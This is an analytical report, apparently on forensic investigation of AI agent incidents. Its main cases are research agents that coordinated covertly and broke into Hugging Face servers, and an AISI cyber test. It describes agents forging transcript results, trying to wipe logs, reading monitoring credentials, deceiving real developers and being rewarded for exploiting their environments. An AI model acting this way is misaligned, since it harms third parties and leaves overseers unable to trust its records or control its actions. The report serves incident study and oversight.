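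Agents also communicated in places that the investigators' copy of the board does not cover, including other parts of the repository, Hugging Face datasets and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the repository. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully, and the estimate does not cover channels outside the repository. A search for agents that deleted messages also found agents writing to each other in the property fields of stored files, which a separate search for alternative channels had missed.

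### Who chose the evidence

When the investigators first arrived at OpenAI, they had about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. The full set arrived late on the last day of that visit, so they had done most of their early work with about an eighth of the entries.

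The search that produced these roughly 285 transcripts used criteria such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the agents' outside base. That is a sensible way to find attackers, but the resulting sample doesn't represent agents in general. If 270 of the 285 had taken part in the attack, for example, participation would appear to be 95%, whereas in the fuller data it was roughly 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58%. A keyword search can also miss an agent that built a tool for the attack but never mentioned the target.

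The later collection of about 1,300 transcripts changed the findings as well as the totals. The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had successfully falsified some results in their own transcripts. With nearly all the participants available, they could also see who wrote and read a message, and so work out which project it belonged to.

The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI supplied transcripts mainly from those that had touched the board. If there were 30,000 agents, the 1,200 participants would be 4% of them. The transcripts can't show how often the rest misbehaved on their own.

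OpenAI also set the boundaries of the investigation. It said it chose June 26 as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the repository that day, and July 13 as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The scope excluded the attacks on OpenAI's systems after July 13, how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether a model did first gain administrator access on June 26.

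Under the agreement, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR could state whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, and it reports that they did not, except where it notes otherwise. The limit on quotations may matter more for questions of intent. The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. Clearly marked paraphrases replaced some of the others, but where the original reasoning was ambiguous, a paraphrase gives readers someone's interpretation of it.

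METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for twice inviting the investigators back after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

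The investigators' own notes also have gaps. They could not consult the transcripts after leaving OpenAI's premises, and they had lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages they quoted. An AI-written summary left unclear whether an agent had gone through with a risky experiment, and they could not check.

### False results in the transcripts

Agents altered tool-call records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. An early search for deception missed these alterations. The investigators found examples while following up that search's results, then searched specifically for tampering.

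In one example, an agent appears to run a command that should print a particular word and then pause. The transcript shows a different word and no pause, and in its next piece of reasoning the agent is pleased that the test has worked. The agents were quite open about such tests in their written reasoning, and a search found no agents planning to manipulate that reasoning.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. The search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks it missed them mainly because the tampering was complex and ran in background processes, which made it hard for the model doing the search to follow.

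All the confirmed cases were small, obvious tests. If an agent gave a false result with the expected wording and a plausible delay, and wrote nothing about it, the signs that exposed the other cases would be absent. METR therefore can't rule out subtler cases, but it gives a reason to doubt that there were many. If agents had hidden some tampering completely, one would also expect to find attempts that were more careful than the crude tests but still detectable, and METR found none.

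This argument is partly convincing, because the agents shared their techniques on the board and had little reason to hide partial successes from one another. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for such reports, and their transcript search had missed some of the crude cases. Their argument is stronger against large-scale concealment than against a few well-made false results.

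Some agents also tried to remove things already in their transcripts. They often edited or deleted logs inside their own sandboxes, but this didn't affect the transcripts investigators read, which other software had produced. Some tried to trigger a container reset, which would have wiped recent entries. A successful reset might also have wiped the evidence that it was deliberate. METR thinks no attempt had succeeded by July 13, mainly because the board records a long series of failures.

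OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet the transcripts that OpenAI supplied contain false results. OpenAI's statement could still be right if graders and monitors read a separate record, but OpenAI does not describe one. METR guesses that a model checking the agents' work would have read the same kind of transcript that METR read.

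OpenAI may instead mean that nobody changed a log after it was written. An unaltered log can still be false if an agent sent the software a false result and the software stored it as received. Signing or fingerprinting the stored file would not reveal this, because the false result would already be in the file.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the server and may have been able to edit or delete messages. OpenAI's table of events shows agents forging an administrator credential on the morning of July 13, so they may have had a week to do this, although METR's discussion of the possibility cites the access they had by July 19. The transcripts show agents trying and failing to change messages, but the investigators had no transcripts from the last six days of that week.

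The investigators attribute most of the surplus messages in their own database to failed posts, but deleted messages would also produce a surplus. One could test for deletions by checking whether each post that the transcripts show the server confirmed is still on the board.

The same table's entry for 17:11 on July 19 records the deletion of containers and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's systems, followed by a cleanup, but does not identify who did this. Responders began stopping the evaluation 26 minutes later. If the agents were responsible, they may have removed evidence before anyone could copy it.

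### Checking transcripts against telemetry

Because a false result in the transcript doesn't change what the machine did, investigators can check the transcript against telemetry that the agent can't write to. If the weather agent's transcript showed a failed command, but the host's process log showed Python running and the firewall recorded a connection, the investigator would know that the transcript was wrong.

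One of the agents used the same principle to test a tampering technique. It issued a command that should have created a file. The transcript showed false output, and the file did not exist. An investigator can also look for such missing effects, though a file may be missing because a later command removed it.

The natural next step would be to compare every command in the transcripts with the hosts' process logs, if those logs survive. A random sample would be less useful. If 200 sampled tool calls all matched the logs, investigators could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of calls were false. But a few tests in each of 96 very long transcripts would make up far less than 1.5% of calls, so the sample would probably miss them all. METR had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, but it could request particular datasets.

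Telemetry needs protection as well. OpenAI reports that on July 19 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a storage service, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, and reading them may not be enough to alter the sensors' data. The alert that started the investigation came at 12:03, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets, so they could not have used them to influence it. An investigator should be more careful with what the sensors recorded later that day. Sending a copy of each entry straight to a separate system with different credentials would remove much of the doubt.

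Responders can also destroy telemetry. OpenAI reimaged the compromised machines, replacing their contents with a clean system, and started to rebuild the whole cluster. This was a reasonable way to remove intruders. Its report says it preserved the old repository's storage and the files on the outside platform, but doesn't say whether it copied the machines' disks before reimaging them.

### Where OpenAI and METR differ

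The two reconstructions are not fully independent. METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and used the companies' timelines for some technical details, and its findings partly informed OpenAI's report. But METR had not seen that report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its scope, so some differences between the two accounts remain. Times are in UTC.

| Matter | OpenAI | METR |
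|---|---|---|
| Start of the main July message board | July 8, 16:01 | July 8, about 23:00 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41; 14 valid credentials | July 10, about 09:40; two working credentials |
| Hugging Face server first returns internal data | July 11, 04:38 | July 11, about 04:40 |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | July 11, about 16:00 |
| Evaluation tasks that may be impossible | 198 of 898 (22%) never solved by any model | 30% to 40%, as estimated by the benchmark's creators |

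The seven-hour difference over when the message board began is probably a matter of definition. Agents posted messages by creating directories with meaningful names. METR describes an agent that discovered it could create directories, made some test entries, and sent its first message to other agents about seven hours later. Seven hours before METR's time of 23:00 is 16:00, almost exactly OpenAI's time, so OpenAI seems to have dated the board from the first directory and METR from the first message.

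The number of credentials is harder to reconcile. The accounts clearly describe the same discovery, since the times are a minute or so apart. The obvious explanation, that the agent found 14 credentials and only two worked, conflicts with OpenAI's account. OpenAI calls all 14 valid and reports that the agent confirmed the associated accounts had write access.

The two teams might have counted different things. A user can hold several credentials, so the 14 could belong to fewer accounts, though it would be odd if they belonged to only two. The agent might also have tested two before the rest, and an AI-written summary might have mentioned only those two. The investigators added at least part of this passage after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer consult the transcript. In the reasoning they quote, the agent refers to "multiple accounts", which fits either number. An incomplete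 summary seems the most likely explanation, but only the transcript or Hugging Face's records could confirm it and establish how many people's credentials the agent took.

The figures for impossible and unsolved tasks also rest on different definitions. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks are impossible, meaning that the software flaw specified in the task can't be exploited. OpenAI counts 22% as unsolved, meaning that no model has ever produced a correct answer. If impossible tasks always went unsolved, OpenAI's figure should be at least as high as the creators'. But according to METR, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so an agent could "solve" an impossible task by cheating. This would account for the difference, but the explanation appears in neither report. The creators' estimate might also be too high.

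The reports also differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face, but that difference concerns the agents' motive more than the records of events.

### AI models as readers

No team could have read these transcripts in the six days available. Many were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens, they would total roughly 4.9 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 160 years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and then read selected passages themselves.

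One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it has not caught, partly because people found the messages hard to interpret without their context.

Summaries that are too charitable to the agent are a more worrying problem. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI summary did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the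 agent it was reading about. Errors that all favour the agent do not cancel out over many transcripts as random errors tend to, and a second opinion from the same model may repeat them.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed any. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful.

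How much such errors matter depends on the finding. One search of about 1,300 transcripts looked for agents that considered warning humans about the attack. It returned ten cases, of which the investigators accepted between three and six as real, and the agent did not try to warn anyone in any of those. Despite this accuracy of 30% to 60%, the conclusion that agents rarely considered warning anyone would stand even if the search had found only half the real cases, because the total would still be at most 12, or less than 1% of the transcripts.

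Other results depend heavily on definitions. Under a strict reading, 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In a set of 1,300 agents, this is the difference between 260 and 650. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting either without its definition would be misleading. The count of 700 attackers also uses a broad definition, which includes agents that only did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials.

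Searching text with fixed rules has similar problems. One search counted 351 messages as automatic reports on the scorer from agents that had already submitted their answers. METR expects most of these to be false matches, because an agent could accidentally trigger its own script and the message would look the same.

Reading a random sample of transcripts by hand shows how far off a count is likely to be. Suppose a model flags 20% of transcripts for some behaviour. People then read a sample and find that the model catches 60% of the real cases and wrongly flags 4% of the others. If *p* is the true share, then 0.20 = 0.60*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.29. The correction is only as accurate as the readers' judgement, and they would need to agree on a definition of the behaviour before they start.

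Hugging Face also relied on AI models, writing in its July 16 disclosure that it had detected and dissected the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". SecurityBrief UK reports that the company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, identify signs of compromise, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

There was less to read here than at OpenAI. At a minute per event, one person could check 17,600 events in about 290 hours, or a little over seven working weeks, so a team could review a good share of the AI's work by hand. The most serious mistake would be to label a real theft as a decoy, since a stolen credential might then stay in use. Replacing credentials as a precaution, as Hugging Face did, reduces this risk even if the analysis is wrong.

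Safeguards like those that had blocked Hugging Face's requests to commercial models also hampered METR, until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for cyber-related requests. An outside investigator without that kind of access might have to use a weaker model and would probably miss more.

### What to keep, and for how long

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al.) distinguishes what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. The second group includes system documentation and access to the system, as well as the logs and tool information already mentioned.

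The Hugging Face case shows that being able to retrieve records matters as much as keeping them. OpenAI could retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, but told the investigators it lacked the time and computing power to do so for every action. When they asked for a much broader set of data in early August, OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time. If OpenAI had stored a time with each tool call, the investigators would not have had to spend part of their six days estimating those times.

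The investigators also could not question the unreleased research model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. This was a sound precaution because the model had just broken into another company, but it rules out some of the most useful experiments unless someone can run them in a secure setting.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and requires their providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's internal evaluation.

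Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in this case. The first file that agents are known to have written to OpenAI's package repository dates from April 20, and the alert that led to the discovery came 90 days later, on July 19. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have been losing the earliest evidence just as its responders began looking for it.

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete transcripts. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up 26 gigabytes, and 30,000 would take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Detailed process logs and copies of sandboxes take up far more space, so a company might reasonably delete those sooner unless an alert gives it a reason to keep them.

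## Whether the agent acted on its own initiative

People often say that the agent in an incident like ROME's acted "on its own". The phrase can cover at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence: nobody requested the action, nobody permitted it, the task did not require it, the developer did not foresee it, and training had not rewarded it. Alibaba's engineers reported that the tunnel and the mining were unrequested and unnecessary, which covers the first and third claims.

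| Claim | Records that test it | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested | Everything the agent read before it acted: the prompt, files, web pages, messages from other agents | Any of this text called for the action |
| Unauthorised | The rules and permissions in force at the time; the consent of whoever owns the affected system | Someone entitled to permit the action had done so |
| Unnecessary | A reference solution, or successful episodes that did without the action | No permitted route led to the goal |
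| Unforeseen | Risk assessments, test results and incident tickets from before the event | The developer had predicted the behaviour or already seen it |
| Unrewarded | The scores of training episodes that contained similar actions | Those episodes tended to score above the average for their tasks |

Only the first claim strictly concerns initiative, and it is weak by itself because an agent issues hundreds of ordinary commands that nobody specifically requested. The other four matter more for deciding whether anything went wrong and who could have prevented it.

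In a variation on the weather program example, some of the claims are true and others are false. Suppose the program comes with a README file that contains advice to run `get_data.py` before the tests, and the agent runs it. The agent was following a request in the README, even though the operator never mentioned the script. The firewall's list permitted only the package mirror, so the script's connection was unauthorised. It was also unnecessary, because the reference solution corrects one line of code and downloads nothing. But an engineer had complained a month earlier that agents kept trying to reach the server the script contacted, so the operator had foreseen the connection. And before someone blocked the route, training episodes in which the agent fetched the file had passed more often than those in which it didn't, so training had rewarded fetching it.

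This agent broke the network policy, but it did not contact the server unprompted. It had never seen the list of permitted addresses, so it was not disobeying an instruction when it broke the policy.

Something similar happened in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had to attack a fictional target and believed they had no internet access. The target's name happened to match a real domain, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It had been prompted to attack a target with that name, but the website's owner had never agreed to an attack.

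### What the Hugging Face agents were asked to do

One of the most secure findings in the case is that the agents' attack on another company's servers was unauthorised. Each of their ExploitGym tasks had a target program to break into and a flag to retrieve, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only one specified flaw in the target and would fail if it used any other approach. Breaking into another company's servers was far outside those instructions, and OpenAI could not have authorised it anyway, because the servers were not OpenAI's. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope.

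On the morning of July 9, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with transcripts from a similar benchmark and posted about it, apparently on its own initiative. Some agents then began looking for Hugging Face credentials. The agent that found working ones a day later was probably carrying out an assignment from another agent, since its reasoning mentions an urgent need to report back.

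Assignments like this were common. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of them, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with this coordinator, but the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Agents assigned to recruit volunteers for risky experiments sometimes pressured them by arguing that the volunteers had no chance of a good score anyway.

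Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. These roughly 480 agents had all seen the same board, so they probably joined because of its messages or what they had in common, rather than each deciding independently.

No agent on the board had the authority to permit anything, but some acted as though the board had it. One noted that the board had no rule against using certain cloud credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was allowed to see what they gave access to. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed one another's requests, but METR did not investigate this.

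### Tasks with no permitted solution

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Soon after the board began, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the scorer didn't check this, and any of the agents could have received full marks by submitting the computed flag.

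The creators estimated that about a third of the tasks were impossible to complete within the rules. The agent that started the board had one of these tasks. It concluded that the flaw it had to use was useless because the target program discarded the flaw's output. It then posted its first request for help.

OpenAI's figures suggest that such tasks mattered a great deal. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, and the other 700 make up 7%. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700). Some unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion much.

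Having an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. If 30,000 agents had shared the tasks evenly, about 6,600 would have had an unsolved one, over five times the number that used the board. OpenAI also found that participation increased with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed. An agent allowed less reasoning had less time to find the board and perhaps less reason to look for it.

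### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." Its records contain earlier examples of most of these. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. After reasoning at length, it tried to reach the internet through the package repository and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, partly by using information from an earlier message board.

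Tests had also produced warning signs. On June 26, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (which describes the model's tested abilities and risks) reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Neither finding concerns the research model that drove most of the attack. The system card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets in testing, which would have been some reassurance.

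OpenAI had good reason to expect the cheating, attempts to reach the internet and unauthorised messages between agents that led up to the incident. It is fair to call the scale unforeseen, because OpenAI had much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to break into another company together.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed training records and found that some episodes had earned rewards for exploiting the environment. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It managed to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, using an interface that could not set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. The second task resembles a small version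 of an impossible ExploitGym task, because the agent could not reach the goal with the tools it had been given.

Tasks that are impossible to pass honestly can have an outsized effect on training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a training system makes 64 attempts at each task, scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and strengthens or weakens behaviour according to how far an attempt scores above or below the task's average. If half the attempts at an ordinary task pass, the average is 0.5, and a successful cheat scores 0.5 above it, the same as an honest pass. If two attempts at an impossible task pass by cheating and the other 62 fail, the average is about 0.03, and each cheat scores 0.97 above it. The system then strengthens each cheat about twice as much as it would on the ordinary task, and there are no honest passes to strengthen.

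OpenAI reports that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of improvised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents first picked up the habit from training with an official collaboration tool, and that rewards then reinforced it.

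These trends fit the explanation that rewards caused the behaviour, but a model that simply became better at finding weaknesses might show the same rise. A more direct test would compare the scores of episodes that probed the environment with those of other attempts at the same tasks. OpenAI gives examples of rewarded episodes but does not give this comparison.

Whether the agent acted on its own initiative also depends on how broadly one describes the action. Training had sometimes rewarded getting around an obstacle when the proper tools were inadequate, but OpenAI reports no case in which training rewarded breaking into another company's servers.

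### Two readings that are both right

One reading is that the agents exceeded their instructions. They knew about a clear restriction and worked hard to get around it. An agent with an impossible task could have reported that the task was impossible and stopped. Neither the task nor the training prevented that.

The other reading is that OpenAI's choices made the behaviour likely. It trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, rewarded some workarounds, gave agents many tasks they couldn't solve, and let some run for days where they could find one another. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This result is preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the prompt or the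 software made the difference, because both changed. Still, OpenAI evidently had considerable control over how likely the behaviour was.

OpenAI could reply that nobody intended the tasks to be impossible, and that it repairs faulty training tasks when it finds them. That reduces its blame for any one faulty task, but does less to excuse continuing evaluations after agents had broken into the package repository.

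The two readings don't conflict, because the first is about whether the agents followed their instructions and the second is about why they were likely not to. Explaining an agent's action by its training doesn't reduce the agent's initiative, since all of a language model's tendencies come from some kind of training and otherwise no agent could show initiative. A message from a peer does reduce it, because the message is an input that called for the action. The agent that started the board and the few that proposed new lines of attack therefore showed the most initiative. Most of the 700 participants showed less, although no human had asked any of them to attack Hugging Face.

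### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The same questions arose, under much looser rules, in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, carried out to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions that AISI classes as unsanctioned. In the most serious sequence, described earlier, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

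The agents were prompted to act as security experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. But it had not "explicitly told" them what they could not do online, according to its technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also had not instructed them to avoid deceiving people.

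AISI intended the agent to stay within the simulated range. According to OpenAI, AISI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside that range and because the task did not require them. The first reason can't be enough on its own, since an agent that downloads a permitted tool also uses a real service outside the range. AISI's judgement therefore combined two of the claims in the table, that the actions were unauthorised and that they were unnecessary.

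Mythos 5's worst actions almost certainly went beyond what it was allowed to do. Its permission to download tools did not cover inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions is less clear. The agent ran a server in its own test environment and used a public service to make it reachable from the internet, to try to attack software inside the range. The target was permitted, and the prompt did not rule out the method. AISI reasonably objected, partly because the server exposed attack code to the public internet, but its objection is based on what it meant to allow rather than on a rule the agent had read.

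"Unsanctioned" is a good word for such a case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls Mythos 5's actions "unauthorized", which could suggest that the agent had been clearly forbidden to take them. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", which places some of the responsibility on whoever worded the request.

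Tasks that seemed impossible may have contributed here too. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI says agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed. Its summary does not show how many of the ten runs had faulty prompts. If most of the ten did but most of the 122 did not, that would be strong evidence that the error contributed.

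The figure of 19 actions also overstates how often agents chose to leave the range, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The number of runs is a fairer measure. The actions occurred in ten runs, made up of nine of Mythos 5's 43, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' combined 44. These runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's other unsanctioned action used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Part of the initiative for those later agents therefore came from another agent, as it did for many agents at OpenAI.

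AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior*, which was available by March 2026, had warned that an agent could become an attacker without anyone hijacking it. The general risk was known, even if AISI had not expected an agent to invent a reviewer to support its own code.

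AISI's records can't show whether training had rewarded similar conduct. Only the developers have the reward histories, and Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it was still analysing the incident.

It is also unclear where Mythos 5 thought the boundary was. It appears to have chosen the open-source project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to the task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, it left the permitted area while believing that the people it was deceiving were inside that area.

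## What it means to say that an AI system intended an action

An agent can act on its own initiative without intending the harm it causes, because intent depends on what the action was for, not where it came from. To establish intent, an investigator has to separate means, which an agent chooses for what they will bring about, from side effects, which the action merely produces. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, which Bob expected but did not intend.

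### A test for what an action was for

Bob lit the fire to get the insurance money, and burning Alice's car was a side effect. He would have left the garage alone if the money had been certain to arrive anyway, but he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. In general, an agent chose action *a* for outcome *O* if it would not have chosen *a* had *O* been guaranteed anyway.

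In symbols, let *V*(*a*) be the value the agent expects from *a*, and let *V*(*a′* | *O*) be the value it would expect from an alternative *a′* if *O* were guaranteed. The agent chose *a* for *O* if

*V*(*a*) > *V*(*a′*), but *V*(*a′* | *O*) ≥ *V*(*a*).

Suppose the insurance pays 100 if the garage burns, and the garage is worth 20. Bob gains 80 by burning it and 0 by leaving it. If he would get the payment either way, he would gain 100 by leaving the garage, so he wouldn't burn it. The payment was therefore his reason for burning it. If instead only the loss of Alice's car were certain either way, he would still gain 0 by leaving the garage, so he would still burn it. Losing the car was therefore a side effect.

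The steps towards a goal also count as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It would skip any step whose result was already guaranteed, so it intends all of them, including the resistance, although it cares only about the coffee.

Ward and colleagues adapted the test from an earlier version in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Both versions are based on finding the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act. They differ on which result counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify what the agent was trying to affect, then treat the best result it thought possible as the intended one.

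Ward and colleagues object to the earlier definition because the best result may be outside the agent's control. In their example, a recommendation algorithm scores points when a user keeps watching, and it does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the earlier definition it intends only the watching that happens while the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' own definition tests each outcome in each set of circumstances, so the algorithm intends the user to watch only where its choice of video affects whether they do.

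A difference that matters more to investigators is that the 2018 definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and preferences, which no log contains, while Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. In this version, an observer fixes an outcome in the agent's surroundings so that the agent's actions cannot change it, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this gives the same answers as their main definition if the agent always makes the best available choice however its surroundings change, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

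### One tunnel with several possible aims

Suppose an agent in training opens a tunnel to an outside machine. The tunnel brings in a file that would help with the task, and it also lets the agent act where the operator can't monitor it. The agent may have wanted the file or to escape supervision. It may also have had no aim and written the command out of habit, since its training text would have included many server guides in which similar commands follow text like that in its context.

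All three explanations can leave the same network record. In each case the model writes the same command, the same program runs it, and the firewall logs the same address, port and time. Later traffic might distinguish them, but often won't. An agent whose only goal was to get the file may leave the tunnel open because nothing in its task rewards closing it, and an agent whose goal was to escape may start by downloading a file. If the tunnel is encrypted, the flow log shows only how many bytes went each way.

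The explanations imply different actions in other circumstances. In an invented example, an agent gains 10 from getting whatever it wants and loses 1 by opening the tunnel. If it wants the file, opening the tunnel is worth 9 and carrying on without the tunnel is worth 0. If the file is already in the sandbox, carrying on is worth 10, so the agent doesn't open the tunnel. If the only change is that the operator has switched off the monitoring, carrying on is still worth 0, so the agent still opens the tunnel.

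| Why the agent opened the tunnel | If the file is already there | If monitoring is already off | If both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fetch the file | No tunnel | Tunnel | No tunnel |
| To escape supervision | Tunnel | No tunnel | No tunnel |
| For both, either being reason enough | Tunnel | Tunnel | No tunnel |
| Out of habit | Tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel |

An investigator who guaranteed only one outcome at a time would mistake an agent with two sufficient reasons for one acting out of habit. For that agent, the tunnel is worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If one outcome is guaranteed, carrying on is worth only 10, so the agent still chooses the tunnel. If both are guaranteed, carrying on is worth 20, and the agent no longer does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have done it for either death alone. An investigator who tested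 one death at a time would conclude that he intended neither.

Real habits are harder to classify than the last row of the table suggests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a conditioned response from an action taken because of its effect on someone else's beliefs. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely.

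Guaranteeing an outcome can also accidentally remove the trigger for an agent's habit. Putting the file in the sandbox changes the text the agent reads. If an error message about the missing file prompted the agent to open the tunnel, it will stop doing so even though it never aimed at anything. Ward and colleagues had a similar difficulty with GPT-4, which translated some French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user. The added words may instead have made it recognise what the text was, or given more weight to its training to avoid harm.

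### How the description changes the answer

The result of the test also depends on how an investigator divides up the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The person intended the impact but not the man's death if the analysis treats them as separate events, but intended both if it treats them as a single event.

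The tunnel raises the same problem. An agent that wants the file has to get past the firewall, so it intends to do that. An investigator who treats getting past the firewall and escaping supervision as one event will conclude that the agent intended to escape. The investigator can make the same mistake in an experiment. If they remove supervision by giving the agent an open, unmonitored connection, the agent will use that connection instead of the tunnel whether it wants only the file or wants to escape.

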